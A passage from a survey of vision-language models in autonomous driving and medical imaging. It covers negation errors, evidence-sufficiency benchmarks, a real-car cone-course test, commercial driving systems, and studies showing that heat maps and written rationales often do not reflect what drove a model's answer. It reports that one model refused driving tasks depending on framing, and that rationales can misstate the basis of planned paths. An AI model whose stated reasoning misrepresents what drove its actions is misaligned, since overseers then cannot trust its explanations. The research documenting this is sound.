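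Gangisetty and colleagues interpret the low rates as a sign that models neglect the images, but the right answer may stay the same when the weather changes. Fog may be a reason to turn on the headlights, for example, but it doesn't add a pedestrian or remove a junction. A perfect model would change its answer as often as the right answer changes, so the 29.2% is hard to interpret without knowing how often that happens. Answers chosen by coin toss would differ in 50% of pairs, so by this measure random guessing would appear to use the images more than any of the six models does.

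PaliGemma's high rate therefore does not prove that it recognizes the weather best. LLaVA-OV changed its answer less often (32.6%) and was more accurate overall. Moondream already said "yes" too often in clear weather, which may explain its low rate, because it had no answer to change when fog made "yes" correct. In those cases, its answer would be wrong for the clear image and right for the foggy one.

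The altered images also raise doubts, because an image generator made the snow and such programs can change other details of a scene. InternVL3's overall rate of 27.9% is lower than its rates for fog, rain and snow (30.9%, 31.5% and 28.8%), which can't be right if the overall rate is an average of the three. The experiment would be more informative with separate rates for pairs in which the right answer changes and pairs in which it stays the same.

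### Questions with "not"

Gangisetty and colleagues also reworded the questions. The models gave consistent answers to 78.5% to 87.1% of the weather questions when the meaning stayed the same. When the new wording contained a negation, five of the six models were right about half the time or less.

A model could get half the answers right by guessing or by overlooking the word "not". If a negation reverses the right answer, a model that always overlooks "not" gets a negated question right only when it gets the original wrong. Such a model with 78.3% accuracy on the original questions would score 21.7% on the negated ones. The table compares this prediction with the measured accuracy, in per cent.

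| | Original questions | Negated, if the model always overlooked "not" | Negated, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 60.1 | 39.9 | 36.6 |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7 | 33.3 | 43.2 |
| LLaVA-OV 8B | 78.3 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7 | 33.3 | 48.6 |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8 | 24.2 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2 | 23.8 | 73.4 |

Moondream did about as badly as a model that always ignores negation would. LLaVA-OV's result is consistent with ignoring "not" in about 60% of the questions and answering the rest as well as usual. For Qwen2.5-VL, the same calculation gives only 5%, so a model of this size can handle negation.

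Qwen2.5-VL did not keep its advantage on the questions about the positions and movements of road users, where it was right for 56.8% of the negated versions and the other five models for 40.6% to 54.0%. The models also answered consistently only 55.3% to 61.1% of the time when these questions were harmlessly reworded. Gangisetty and colleagues' conclusion that the models' difficulty is specific to negation therefore holds for the weather questions but not for these.

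Yes-or-no questions are also a poor way to test negation. Answering "No" to "Should the car not stop?" can mean either that the car should stop or that it shouldn't. Some of the models' errors may be misunderstandings of this kind.

*NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) avoided the ambiguity by giving each question two possible answers. "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?", with the author and another person as the options. On 7,379 such questions, 20 generative VLMs scored on average 29.7 points lower than on the original versions. The best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, dropped from 92.2% to 72.7%. People answered 89% of a sample of 100 questions correctly, and most of their errors came from a lack of specialist knowledge.

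In some model families, medium-sized models did worse on the negated questions than small ones, and performance rose again only in the largest. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to two abilities developing at different times. A model that gets better at finding the author but still overlooks "not" will choose the author more reliably, and so be wrong more often.

All these models are now old or small. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) gives the most recent figures, which are the share of answers that changed when a question was negated. On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, Claude Sonnet 5 changed 73.7% of its answers and GPT-5.6 Luna 61.4%. The open model Gemma 3-27B changed 77.5%, so newer commercial models are not clearly ahead. A changed answer can still be wrong, so these figures don't measure accuracy.

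### Where the negation gets lost

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, found an extreme form of the problem in contrastive encoders. They had CLIP choose among four captions for an image. CLIP chose the right caption 82% of the time when that caption named things that were present, but 3% of the time when it only named something absent. Guessing would have given 25%.

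The result is so far below chance because the models overlook "not". Suppose an image shows a cyclist and no bus. "This image does not include a bus" is right, and "This image does not include a cyclist" is wrong. A model that ignores "not" favors the wrong caption, because it names something in the picture. Alhamoud and colleagues call this *affirmation bias*. This differs from the affirmation gap, which measures how readily a model says "yes".

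Researchers plotted CLIP's text vectors and found that those for statements that something was present overlapped with those for statements that it was absent. They blame the training data, since people who caption a photograph rarely list what isn't in it. A model trained on such captions can match nearly every image with its caption while ignoring "no" and "not", just as it can while ignoring word order.

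To test this explanation, Alhamoud and colleagues trained CLIP further on about 30 million captions that mention absent objects. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about COCO photographs rose from 39.2% to 47.3%. Training on ordinary captions for the same collection of images lowered it to 34.7%, so the gain came from the negations, not the extra training. Adding multiple-choice questions to the negation training raised accuracy to 54.4%, but CLIP was then worse at finding the right image for an ordinary caption than it was after training on ordinary captions alone.

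Data may not be the whole explanation. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that the way these models compare images and texts is also a cause. *HANCLIP* (2026), a later method for improving them, helped more with captions that mention both a present and an absent object than with purely negative ones.

This account applies only partly to the driving models, which are generative. Their language model reads the question directly, without using CLIP's text encoder. But their training may have a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues found the word "not" in only 1.1% of the conversations used to train LLaVA. Language models also have trouble with negation when there is no image. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was written as a prefix or as the word "not".

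### "Should" and "should not" at a traffic light

Different faults can produce the same score. In an invented example, a car approaches a junction twice, once with a red light and once with a green light and a clear road. Each time, the model has to answer two questions, "Should the car stop?" and "Should the car not stop?" Answering "yes" to the second means the car should drive on.

| | Red, "should" | Red, "should not" | Green, "should" | Green, "should not" | Correct |
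|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Yes | No | No | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| Model A always says "yes" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 of 4 |
| Model B sees the light but overlooks "not" | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 of 4 |
| Model C understands "not" but ignores the light | Yes | No | Yes | No | 2 of 4 |

All three models score 50%. At the red light, models A and B answer yes both when asked whether the car should stop and when asked whether it should not. If the car's software used only the second question, the car would drive through the red light. Software that always used both questions would detect the contradiction and could slow the car down, but it couldn't determine which answer was right.

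Model C's answers never contradict each other, so this check would not detect its fault. It would stop the car at the green light for no reason. The fault shows only when the light changes and the wording stays the same. A test of driving models therefore has to vary both the image and the question, just as Winoground pairs two images with two captions.

### When the right answer is that the evidence is missing

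In the tests so far, a model gains nothing by saying that it can't tell. Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, made this the right answer in half of the cases in their benchmark, DriveAnswer. Each of its 20,151 questions has a version with *strong evidence*, where the model receives all the images it needs, and a version with *weak evidence*, where some of those images are missing and the model should abstain.

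For example, a question might be whether a white van is moving. The strong-evidence version shows the van at several moments, so the model can compare its positions, while the weak-evidence version shows it only once. The correct answer is the same in both, but one frame isn't enough to determine it. In about 60% of the weak versions, everything mentioned in the question is still visible.

Nguyen and colleagues use these main measures:

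- *Strong accuracy* is the share of questions answered correctly with strong evidence.
- *Weak abstention* is the share of questions on which the model abstains with weak evidence.
- *Pair success* is the share of questions for which it does both.
- *Unnecessary abstention* is the share of questions on which it abstains despite strong evidence.
- *Joint success* is the share of all questions for which the model achieves pair success and also draws sufficiently accurate boxes around all the required evidence.

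The table gives the results in per cent for the 2,830 test questions about positions, movements and changes in the scene.

| | Strong accuracy | Weak abstention | Pair success | Unnecessary abstention | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.31 | 69.47 | 44.35 | 6.54 | 21.55 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.81 | 49.26 | 17.42 | 11.77 | 7.49 |
| Molmo2-ER | 53.64 | 41.02 | 14.13 | 17.39 | 0.00 |
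| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.44 | 44.06 | 13.71 | 13.18 | 0.04 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.47 | 29.33 | 8.62 | 6.64 | 0.00 |

Even the best model handled fewer than half of the pairs correctly. The problem is clearest in questions about whether something is moving. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83.23% of them correctly when given several frames, but abstained in only 1.71% of cases when given a single frame.

Answering from one frame may be reasonable. A driver who sees a car in the middle of a fast lane will assume that it is moving, and will usually be right. DriveAnswer counts such a guess as a failure and doesn't let the model answer "probably". However, a reviewer who checked 120 pairs agreed that the weak evidence was insufficient in 117 of them.

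The near-zero joint scores probably reflect difficulty drawing boxes more than difficulty with driving questions. Three of the models almost never placed a box accurately, even when they correctly reported that an object was present. Nguyen and colleagues also asked for the boxes separately from the answers, so a correct box doesn't prove that the model used that part of the image for its answer.

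A control without any images gave a very different result from DriveBench. Gemma-4-12B abstained on 96.42% of the questions that were answerable with the images. It therefore detected that it had no view of the road at all, yet it answered about 30% of the questions when its images lacked the decisive evidence. The option to abstain may explain much of the contrast with DriveBench, where the models had to choose among descriptions of the traffic.

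A separate set of 161 questions asked whether the car should proceed, slow down or stop. With strong evidence, the five models answered 6.21% to 63.35% of the questions correctly, while always answering "slow" would have been correct for 77.02%. With weak evidence, four of the models never abstained. The strong evidence includes frames from after the moment of decision, so these questions do not test actual driving.

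Nguyen and colleagues tested no closed frontier models, and GPT-4o, the strongest commercial model in DriveBench, is several generations old. No results on either benchmark appear to have been published for frontier models of late 2026.

Nguyen and colleagues trained Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B on both versions of each question, teaching them to answer when the evidence was strong and abstain when it was weak. Pair success rose from 44.35% to 81.20% for Gemma and from 17.42% to 82.86% for Qwen. Further training in drawing boxes raised Gemma's joint success from 42.79% to 62.37%.

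The trained models may have learned a shortcut, however. For many questions, the weak version contains fewer images, so a model could learn to abstain whenever it receives only one. After training, Gemma scored perfectly on questions that depend on a second camera or a second moment, which would fit this explanation. On questions about lanes and crossings, its accuracy with strong evidence fell from 54.59% to 50.81%, so it had become better at abstaining but not at reading the road. The control without images does not show whether Gemma learned the shortcut, because Nguyen and colleagues ran it before the training. They could test for the shortcut by adding irrelevant frames to the weak versions until both versions had the same number of images.

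## Vision-language models driving a real car

Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) tested four general-purpose models in *DrivingBench* by having them steer a Toyota Corolla around a cone course in an empty car park, while a safety driver kept a foot over the brake. Only GPT-6 Astra finished the course, on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past the halfway point.

### Three tools and a cone course

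The models ran on a laptop and controlled the car through three tools:

- **observe** returns pictures from two forward-facing cameras, the car's speed and steering, and the time left on the current command.
- **set_motion** sets a direction, a steering strength from 0 to 100%, a speed of up to 3.5 m/s and a duration of 5 to 60 seconds.
- **stop_now** brakes at once.

The car follows each command until a new one replaces it, and brakes if the command runs out first. Until then, the car keeps moving while the model processes an image. If the car is moving at 1 m/s and the model takes five seconds to respond to an image with a command to turn, the car will start turning five metres past where the image was taken.

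The course was 127 m long, with one left turn and two right turns, and ended in an area marked by blue cones. Each model had up to three attempts in a single conversation. After a failed attempt, the researchers asked the model to reflect on what had gone wrong. They measured progress as the furthest point along the course's centerline that the car reached while staying within 4 m of it.

| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Median time from the last tool call to a motion command |
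|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | – | 4.9 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% | 22.2 s |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% | 12.5 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5.4 s |

Astra reached the blue cones 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command, averaging about a third of walking speed. Ramabadran and colleagues expect a person to need well under a minute, but they did not time anyone. Astra's first attempt scored 49% with a limit of 4 m, but it would have scored 17% with a limit of 3 m because the car swung wide before recovering.

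### Perception, timing, control and refusal

Most failures began with errors in perception. Eight of the eleven attempts ended at the first turn, within about 15 m of the start. In all eight, the model misjudged where the lane ran relative to a diagonal line of cones, although both edges of the lane were visible in the pictures. Sol assumed that green cones marked the left edge and red ones the right, although the colours meant nothing. Fable mistook the lane's left edge for its right edge. As with the swapped captions, the models recognised the objects but got the relation between them wrong.

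This diagnosis is less certain than a controlled test would be, because it rests largely on the reasons the models gave with their commands and on their later reflections. Sol and Grok also described their mistakes fairly accurately and then made them again. Before its third attempt, Sol called the cones' colours irrelevant, but it ended up in the same place as before.

Timing made some of these errors worse. In its second attempt, Grok sent its last command 17 seconds after its last picture, and the car rolled 7.4 m in between. Fable usually let each command run out before sending the next, so the car was moving for only 15% of Fable's second attempt. Stopping between commands is safer than driving on an old picture, but it made steering harder because the wheel took about 4.0 seconds to reach a new position when the car was stopped and 1.9 seconds when it was rolling.

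Slow thinking does not explain the ranking. Sol was almost as quick as Astra but got the least far, while Fable was the slowest but came second.

The two longest failed attempts ended mainly because of poor control. In its first attempt, Astra judged too early that the car was aligned, straightened the wheel and commanded a speed of 1.5 m/s. It then commanded a full right turn too late. Fable's third attempt ended when the model commanded 30% steering for a bend that needed much more.

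The car and the instructions share some of the blame. Sol once asked for 1 m/s and got 2.8 m/s. The prompt stated that a 90-degree turn with full steering would take about 60 seconds at 1 m/s. The measured turning radius was about 16 m, so a quarter circle is

$$\frac{\pi}{2}\times 16\ \text{m}\approx 25\ \text{m}$$

and takes about 25 seconds. After its second attempt, Fable remarked that the car had turned far more than it expected, and it planned to use 30% steering by default. The wrong figure may therefore have contributed to the weak turn that ended its third attempt, although Fable also used full steering earlier in that attempt.

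When Ramabadran and colleagues were developing the test, Astra often refused to control a real car, while Sol agreed under the same conditions. Astra's decision depended on how the prompt and the tools presented the task. With the final version, every model drove on every attempt, so the scores include no refusals. Refusing may well be the right choice for a model that nobody has trained to drive, so it is not a failure of skill. But a car's owner can't rely on refusal as a safeguard if it depends on how the task is presented.

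### What four models on one course can show

Astra's success is good evidence of visual grounding. The prompt described the course as a backwards U, which is not enough to keep a car between two lines of cones. A model that relied on the wording alone, as some may have done in DriveBench, could hardly have finished. Astra also could not have just repeated earlier commands, because its first attempt had ended before the second half of the course. It looked at the scene 33 times on its successful run, compared with 13 on the first.

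One success is not enough to estimate how often Astra would succeed. Each model had only one conversation, and the attempts within it were not independent. The ranking also compares agent applications as well as models, since each model ran in an application with its own instructions and delays. All the models ran at medium reasoning effort. More reasoning might have helped them read the cones, but the car would also have kept moving for longer without a new command.

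The safety driver ended all ten failed attempts by braking, so nobody knows how many would have led to a collision. The car never reached 3 m/s (11 km/h), and the course had no traffic or traffic lights. At 50 km/h, a car covers 68 m in the 4.9 seconds that Astra typically took to send a command.

DrivingBench also can't show whether models that do badly on road questions drive badly, because none of these four models appears to have a published score on DriveBench or DriveAnswer.

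### Language models in commercial driving systems

Companies that develop self-driving cars train their models on driving data, whereas the four models in DrivingBench probably had little or no such training. Some of these companies' models are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which are VLMs trained further to produce actions as well as text. One example is Alpamayo-R1, from the chip maker NVIDIA. According to *Training Cars to Reason*, it receives text commands, a record of the car's recent movement and two seconds of video from each of four cameras. It returns written reasoning and a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

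According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the British company Wayve presented a model in 2024 called LINGO-2 that predicted a path and commented on its driving decisions. Wayve tested it on public roads as well as in a simulator.

NVIDIA's newer Alpamayo 2 Super has about 30 billion parameters. According to NVIDIA, developers mostly run it in the cloud to label driving videos and to train smaller models to imitate it, which is called *distillation*. The smaller models then run in the car. NVIDIA also reports that Alpamayo 2 Super came first among nearly 40 models on LingoQA, 15.1 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But NVIDIA ran this comparison itself, and the rivals it named are old. LingoQA also consists of questions about driving, so a high score does not show that a car will follow a safe path.

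Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, gives its VLM a narrower role. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with three main parts:

1. A *sensor fusion encoder* combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It locates objects and allows quick reactions.
2. A *driving VLM*, trained with the help of Google's Gemini, interprets rare and complicated scenes from camera images.
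3. A *world decoder* uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's path.

Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lane beside it may be physically clear, so distance measurements alone give no reason to stop. The VLM can signal that the car should turn around or take another route.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the VLM does not drive alone because VLMs are "too slow for real-time control" and lack sufficient spatial awareness on their own. The same two weaknesses stood out in DrivingBench. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov gives the example of something appearing from behind a parked car, when milliseconds matter.

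Wayve relies more heavily on a single learned system. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, agrees with a description of the system as a large neural network that turns sensor data into movement, a design called *end-to-end* driving. IoT Insider contrasts it with Alpamayo because Wayve emphasizes learning to drive more than reasoning about a scene. The tests of LINGO-2 therefore do not show that a language model chooses the path in Wayve's current cars.

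Those cars have carried passengers in London since September 2026, as Wayve (2026) announced. The Free Press Journal's *Wayve, Uber Launch London's 1st Self-Driving Taxis With Human Safety Drivers* (2026) reports that a person sits behind the wheel and can brake or take over. Popa (2026) writes in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the law requires this because the cars are licensed as private hire vehicles.

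Carmakers plan to sell the technology too. Mercedes-Benz intends to put Wayve's software into its cars within two years, according to Lambert's *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* (2026). Nissan plans to launch a driver-assistance system that uses the software in Japan in fiscal year 2027. Its prototypes carry 11 cameras, five radar sensors and a lidar, according to S&P Global's *AutoTechInsight News* (2025). The models in DrivingBench had only two forward-facing camera views.

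### Separate checks on the path

The companies do not expect training to remove every error. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that Wayve can't just add data "and hope that hallucinations go away", so the design has to be safe. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, warns in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models hallucinate.

Waymo uses a validation layer in the car to check every path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. NVIDIA instead runs a learned end-to-end system alongside a conventional safety system in its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which Kani describes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*. Wayve's software produces what Shirouzu calls a safety map of the traffic and identifies safe paths on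 it. He also reports the usual objection to end-to-end driving, that it is hard to tell why the car chose a particular path.

A check is most useful if it does not share the errors of the system it checks. Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but the layer also uses AI. According to Waymo's 2025 account, the world decoder that generates the path also produces signals for validating it. If the decoder misses an obstacle, those signals might omit it too. Waymo does not explain how much the layer depends on these signals.

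### How far errors on road questions carry over

A VLM's error about the road affects the car's path if the VLM's output influences that path and nothing else in the car corrects the error. In DrivingBench, only the model's commands steered the car, so when the model misread a line of cones, the car made a wrong turn. This is the clearest evidence that errors found in question-answering tests can also occur in driving, because the mistake was about left and right, which models also get wrong in those tests.

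Commercial systems may inherit such weaknesses from the general models behind them. Waymo built its driving VLM with Gemini, and distillation can pass a large model's mistakes on to the small model in the car. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025), by Sathyam and Li of the robotaxi company Zoox, lists hallucinations and failures in unfamiliar situations among the unsolved problems.

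There are also good reasons to expect that many errors will not carry over to a real car. Most of the models in DriveBench had no special training for driving, and such training can change a model a great deal, as it did for Gemma on DriveAnswer. Other sensors also help. Lidar and radar still measure where a van is when a VLM places it on the wrong side of the road, and they keep working if every camera image turns black.

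A model driving a car can also correct a bad turn after its next look at the road, whereas a test question is marked wrong after one bad answer. Astra corrected its course after swinging wide in its first attempt, but the same attempt ended when another correction came too late. This advantage therefore depends on having enough time and space.

The other sensors and the checks protect much better against errors about where things are than against errors about what they mean. Suppose a police officer signals a car to stop at a green light and the VLM misreads the gesture as permission to drive on. The lane is clear and the light is green, so a check for collisions and traffic signals would not catch the mistake. Some other part of the system would have to interpret the gesture correctly. But Waymo uses its VLM for this kind of scene because the rest of the system has less information to rely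 on there.

A model's failure to tell left from right in a photograph is weak evidence that a car with lidar will steer the wrong way. A failure to interpret an unusual scene, or to detect that evidence is missing, is more concerning if the car relies on the model for that judgement. Developers could measure the risk in a simulator by replacing the VLM's output with a wrong one and counting how often the car takes a dangerous path. Waymo has a suitable simulator, but neither of its two accounts reports such an experiment.

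Crash figures describe the whole car, so they don't show how often its VLM was wrong or whether the VLM helped. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, reports 82% to 92% fewer crashes, depending on severity, than average human drivers have over the same distance. These are Waymo's own figures, for more than 170 million miles up to December 2025. They are evidence that a system containing a VLM can drive safely.

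The same caution applies to failures on the road. *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London* (Ziady, 2026) mentions a CNN investigation that found Waymo cars running red lights and driving into oncoming traffic. Both failures sound like the errors in the question tests, but the article does not name a cause. A fault in a sensor, the world decoder or the map could cause the same manoeuvre. To attribute a failure to the VLM, investigators would need a record of what it passed to the rest of the system just before it.

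## What explanations and internal analysis reveal about these failures

After a car runs a red light or a model places fluid on the wrong side of the chest, investigators will probably look first at the explanation that came with the decision. This explanation may be a heat map laid over the image or a *rationale*, the written reasoning a model gives with its answer. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what actually determined the answer. A convincing explanation that is not faithful can hide that the model swapped roles or ignored the image. Researchers can also examine the numbers inside the model.

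### Heat maps

A heat map gives each part of an image a number and displays high numbers in bright colours. One common kind uses *attention*. When a language model computes its next word, it draws on the vectors of earlier words and image patches, and attention weights determine how much each of them contributes. The weights add up to 1, and the heat map displays those of the image patches. For the photograph of the grazing horse, they might look like this (invented numbers):

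| Caption | Horse | Grass | Background | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the horse is eating the grass" | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| "the grass is eating the horse" | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

Both captions mention the same two things, so the maps can be identical even if the model prefers the wrong caption. A bright spot where the mouth meets the grass would not help tell the captions apart, because that place is relevant to both. The map gives each place a single number, which cannot show the direction of a relation between two places.

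A model that ignores the image can also produce a convincing attention map. If the map always shows the highest weight in full red, it looks the same whether the image receives 20% of the model's attention or 0.2%.

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested such maps on chest radiographs. They divided each radiograph into 256 squares, covered the squares with grey one at a time, and measured how much this weakened the model's preference for its answer. This produced a second map, showing which squares the answer depended on. They then calculated how closely the two maps agreed in ranking the squares, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order).

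The agreement was −0.098 for MedGemma-4B and −0.117 for Qwen3-VL-8B, which was tested with larger squares. On a second collection of radiographs, the agreement for MedGemma-4B was +0.061. All three values are close to zero, so a doctor can learn almost nothing from the bright squares about which squares mattered.

LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, had the highest agreement in the main test, +0.137, so its map was the most faithful by this measure. But the map was also the least useful, because the model gave the same answer without the radiograph 99.1% of the time. A doctor who saw only the map would not have known that the model barely used the image.

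Covering one square at a time is a weak test when a finding extends over many squares, because the rest of the finding stays visible. Sadanandan and Behzadan also do not report this agreement for the two conventional image classifiers they used as controls, so it is unclear how high a good map would score.

They also found that no method placed more than 22% of a VLM's heat map inside the area that radiologists had outlined. This sounds worse than it is, because one of the classifiers, which they count as passing the test, had only 20.9% of its map there. One version of MedGemma had 18.9% inside the outline, against 13.0% in a shuffled comparison, so its map had some connection with the finding.

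A bright spot in the wrong place on a heatmap doesn't prove that the model used the wrong evidence, either. *Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) found that the image vectors with the most influence on an answer often belong to patches outside the object the question is about. Image encoders mix information between patches, so the vector for a patch of sky may contain information about a horse elsewhere in the image.

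*MedXplain-VQA* (2025) describes a system that passes highlighted image regions to a second step, which writes an explanation. If those regions don't reflect what the model relied on, the explanation may repeat the error in a more convincing form. Few kinds of medical image allow a thorough check of the highlighted regions. According to *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026), chest radiographs are the only ones for which researchers have both large sets of expert outlines and programs that can realistically edit a chosen region.

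### Rationales

A model's rationale can expose a role swap because it can state who is doing what, as when a model writes that the grass is eating the horse. Wrong reasoning is harder to interpret when the answer is right. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (2024) found flawed reasoning behind over a third of GPT-4V's correct answers to clinical image challenges.

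GPT-4V is now several generations old, but models trained to reason at length have a similar problem. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) separated the steps that describe the image from those that draw conclusions, and used other VLMs to judge whether each description matched the image. They found that a model can reach the right answer through false descriptions, or describe the image correctly and still answer wrongly. Having models rewrite the false descriptions reduced their number but did not change accuracy.

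This method checks whether a description is true, not whether it led to the answer. A model might correctly mention a shadow on the lung but have answered "pneumonia" because the question mentioned a cough. Models have also written detailed reports on radiographs they never received, so a rationale isn't even evidence that the model had an image.

An experimenter has to change something to find out whether a model's stated reason affects its answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) has the model mention only the objects relevant to its decision and then answer with this explanation in view. An experimenter can then test whether those objects affect the answer, for example by removing one of them from the image.

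A model's answer can also contradict its stated reason because the task is difficult. Suppose a model says it calls an apple red if more than half of its skin is red, but then calls an apple red when only 40% of its skin is. It may have misjudged the area rather than disregarded its rule. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) criticises earlier tests for confusing difficulty with unfaithfulness. Its own test separates them, and it concludes that people follow their stated rules while VLMs do not.

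### Stated reasons and planned paths

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a driving model's written reasoning affects the path it plans. They trained several versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 50,000 driving scenes. The versions differed in whether they received camera images, whether they received text about the car's speed, past movement and route, and whether they wrote out their reasoning. The table gives their scores, out of 100, for a three-second path. One score compares the path with a human driver's, and the other comes from a simulation.

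| Images | Speed, past movement and route | Reasoning | Compared with human driver | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No | Yes | No | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Neither the reasoning nor the images made a noticeable difference. Over three seconds, a car mostly keeps moving as it was, so a model can score well by extending the car's past movement. This is partly a defect of the benchmark, but a model trained to do well on it learns the same shortcut.

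In the version that wrote out its reasoning, Song and colleagues replaced the stated decision with an incompatible one from another scene, and the score hardly changed (92.39). When they swapped left and right in the record of the car's past movement, the planned turn reversed too, but the written reasoning still supported the original turn. This happened in every case they checked. After a crash, investigators who relied on the written reasoning would look for the cause in the wrong place.

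Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, studied four existing driving models, including NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1. They edited each model's own reasoning and had it plan the path again. One edit turned "nudge left" because of a truck on the right into "nudge right" because of a truck on the left. Any change of wording can shift the path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

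$$\Delta = D(\text{changed meaning}) - D(\text{paraphrase})$$

Here *D* is the distance between the new path and the original one. If changing the meaning of the stated reason moves the path by 0.5 m and paraphrasing it moves the path by 0.4 m, the meaning accounts for only 0.1 m. Across the four models, changing the meaning had a small effect compared with blanking the cameras. These models therefore used their images more than the models of Song and colleagues did, but the stated reason had little effect on the path.

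Ignoring a false reason can be sensible. If the cameras show a truck on the left, a model should not steer into it because someone has edited its text. The experiment is strong evidence that the text does not control the path, but it doesn't show that the model plans badly. One of the four models has a planner that does not receive the written text directly, so a weak effect is unsurprising in that model.

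Manalu and colleagues also removed the object named in the reasoning from the camera images and ran the model again. If the object is a stopped truck, there are four possible outcomes:

| Reason after removal | Path after removal | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | Both depend on the truck |
| Changes | Stays the same | The path does not depend on the stated reason |
| Stays the same | Changes | The text no longer explains the path |
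| Stays the same | Stays the same | The truck did not matter to either |

Even the first outcome does not prove that the reason caused the path, because the model may have derived each from the image separately. Manalu and colleagues conclude from the two experiments that reasoning and behaviour are only weakly connected.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, which allows the image to influence the path only through the written reasoning. If someone replaces "keep the lane" with "turn right", the model must plan a right turn. Such a model would be easy to audit, but one false sentence could send the car off the road because the model could not use the camera images to correct the error.

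### How generative models bind features to objects

Internal analysis can show which step failed. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how Qwen2-VL-7B keeps track of which colour belongs to which shape. They gave it an image of several coloured shapes and an unfinished caption that described all but one. The middle layers of the language model computed the position of the missing object, and later layers used this position to retrieve the object's colour and shape. The model therefore uses position as a label to link an object's features.

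To test this, the researchers swapped the position labels of two objects inside the model without changing the image. When asked for the colour of one shape, the model gave the colour of the other. In the layers that retrieve features, the swap worked in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the pair of positions.

The model made more mistakes when objects shared colours and shapes, such as a red square, a red circle and a blue square. The position labels were weaker in these images. The researchers replaced the internal vector containing the label with an average vector for the same position from images with more distinct objects. The table shows the percentage of times the model then described the missing object correctly.

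| | Distinct objects | Shared colours and shapes | Shared, after the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 objects | 99 | 89 | 94 |
| 16 objects | 79 | 59 | 70 |

The replacement recovered about half of the loss, so weak position labels are one cause of these mistakes. The replacement is not a practical fix, because the experimenter has to know where the missing object is.

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, found that the position information in five VLMs comes mainly from the image encoder, which spreads it over strips of background around each object. When they swapped only the vectors of two coloured squares, the answer usually stayed the same, but when they also swapped the surrounding strips, it changed to the other square. A heat map with bright patches of background may therefore show evidence that the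 model uses.

Cui and colleagues then strengthened the position information in the models' image vectors for photographs of everyday scenes. They trained probes to predict an object's position and added the probes' learned directions to every vector. Accuracy on questions about left, right, above and below rose from 60% to 82% for Qwen2-VL-2B and from 53% to 72% for Gemma-3-4B. This corrected 54.5% and 40.2% of the models' mistakes, while adding random directions corrected 13.1% and 9.6%.

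They adjusted the strength of the change for each image, which inflates these figures because some strength may produce the right answer by chance. But the gains persisted when they chose the strength beforehand using other images. The change lowered scores by at most five points on seven tests unrelated to position.

Neither study tested whether models can identify who does what to whom. Position helps to tell two people apart, but it doesn't determine their roles, just as the horse is eating the grass whichever side it stands on. The model also has to identify the action in the image and connect each participant with a role. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) found that training on images can shift a model from binding by position to binding by meaning, but its experiments used text. There appears to be no comparable intervention that repairs role swaps in a generative VLM.

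### Information that is present but not used

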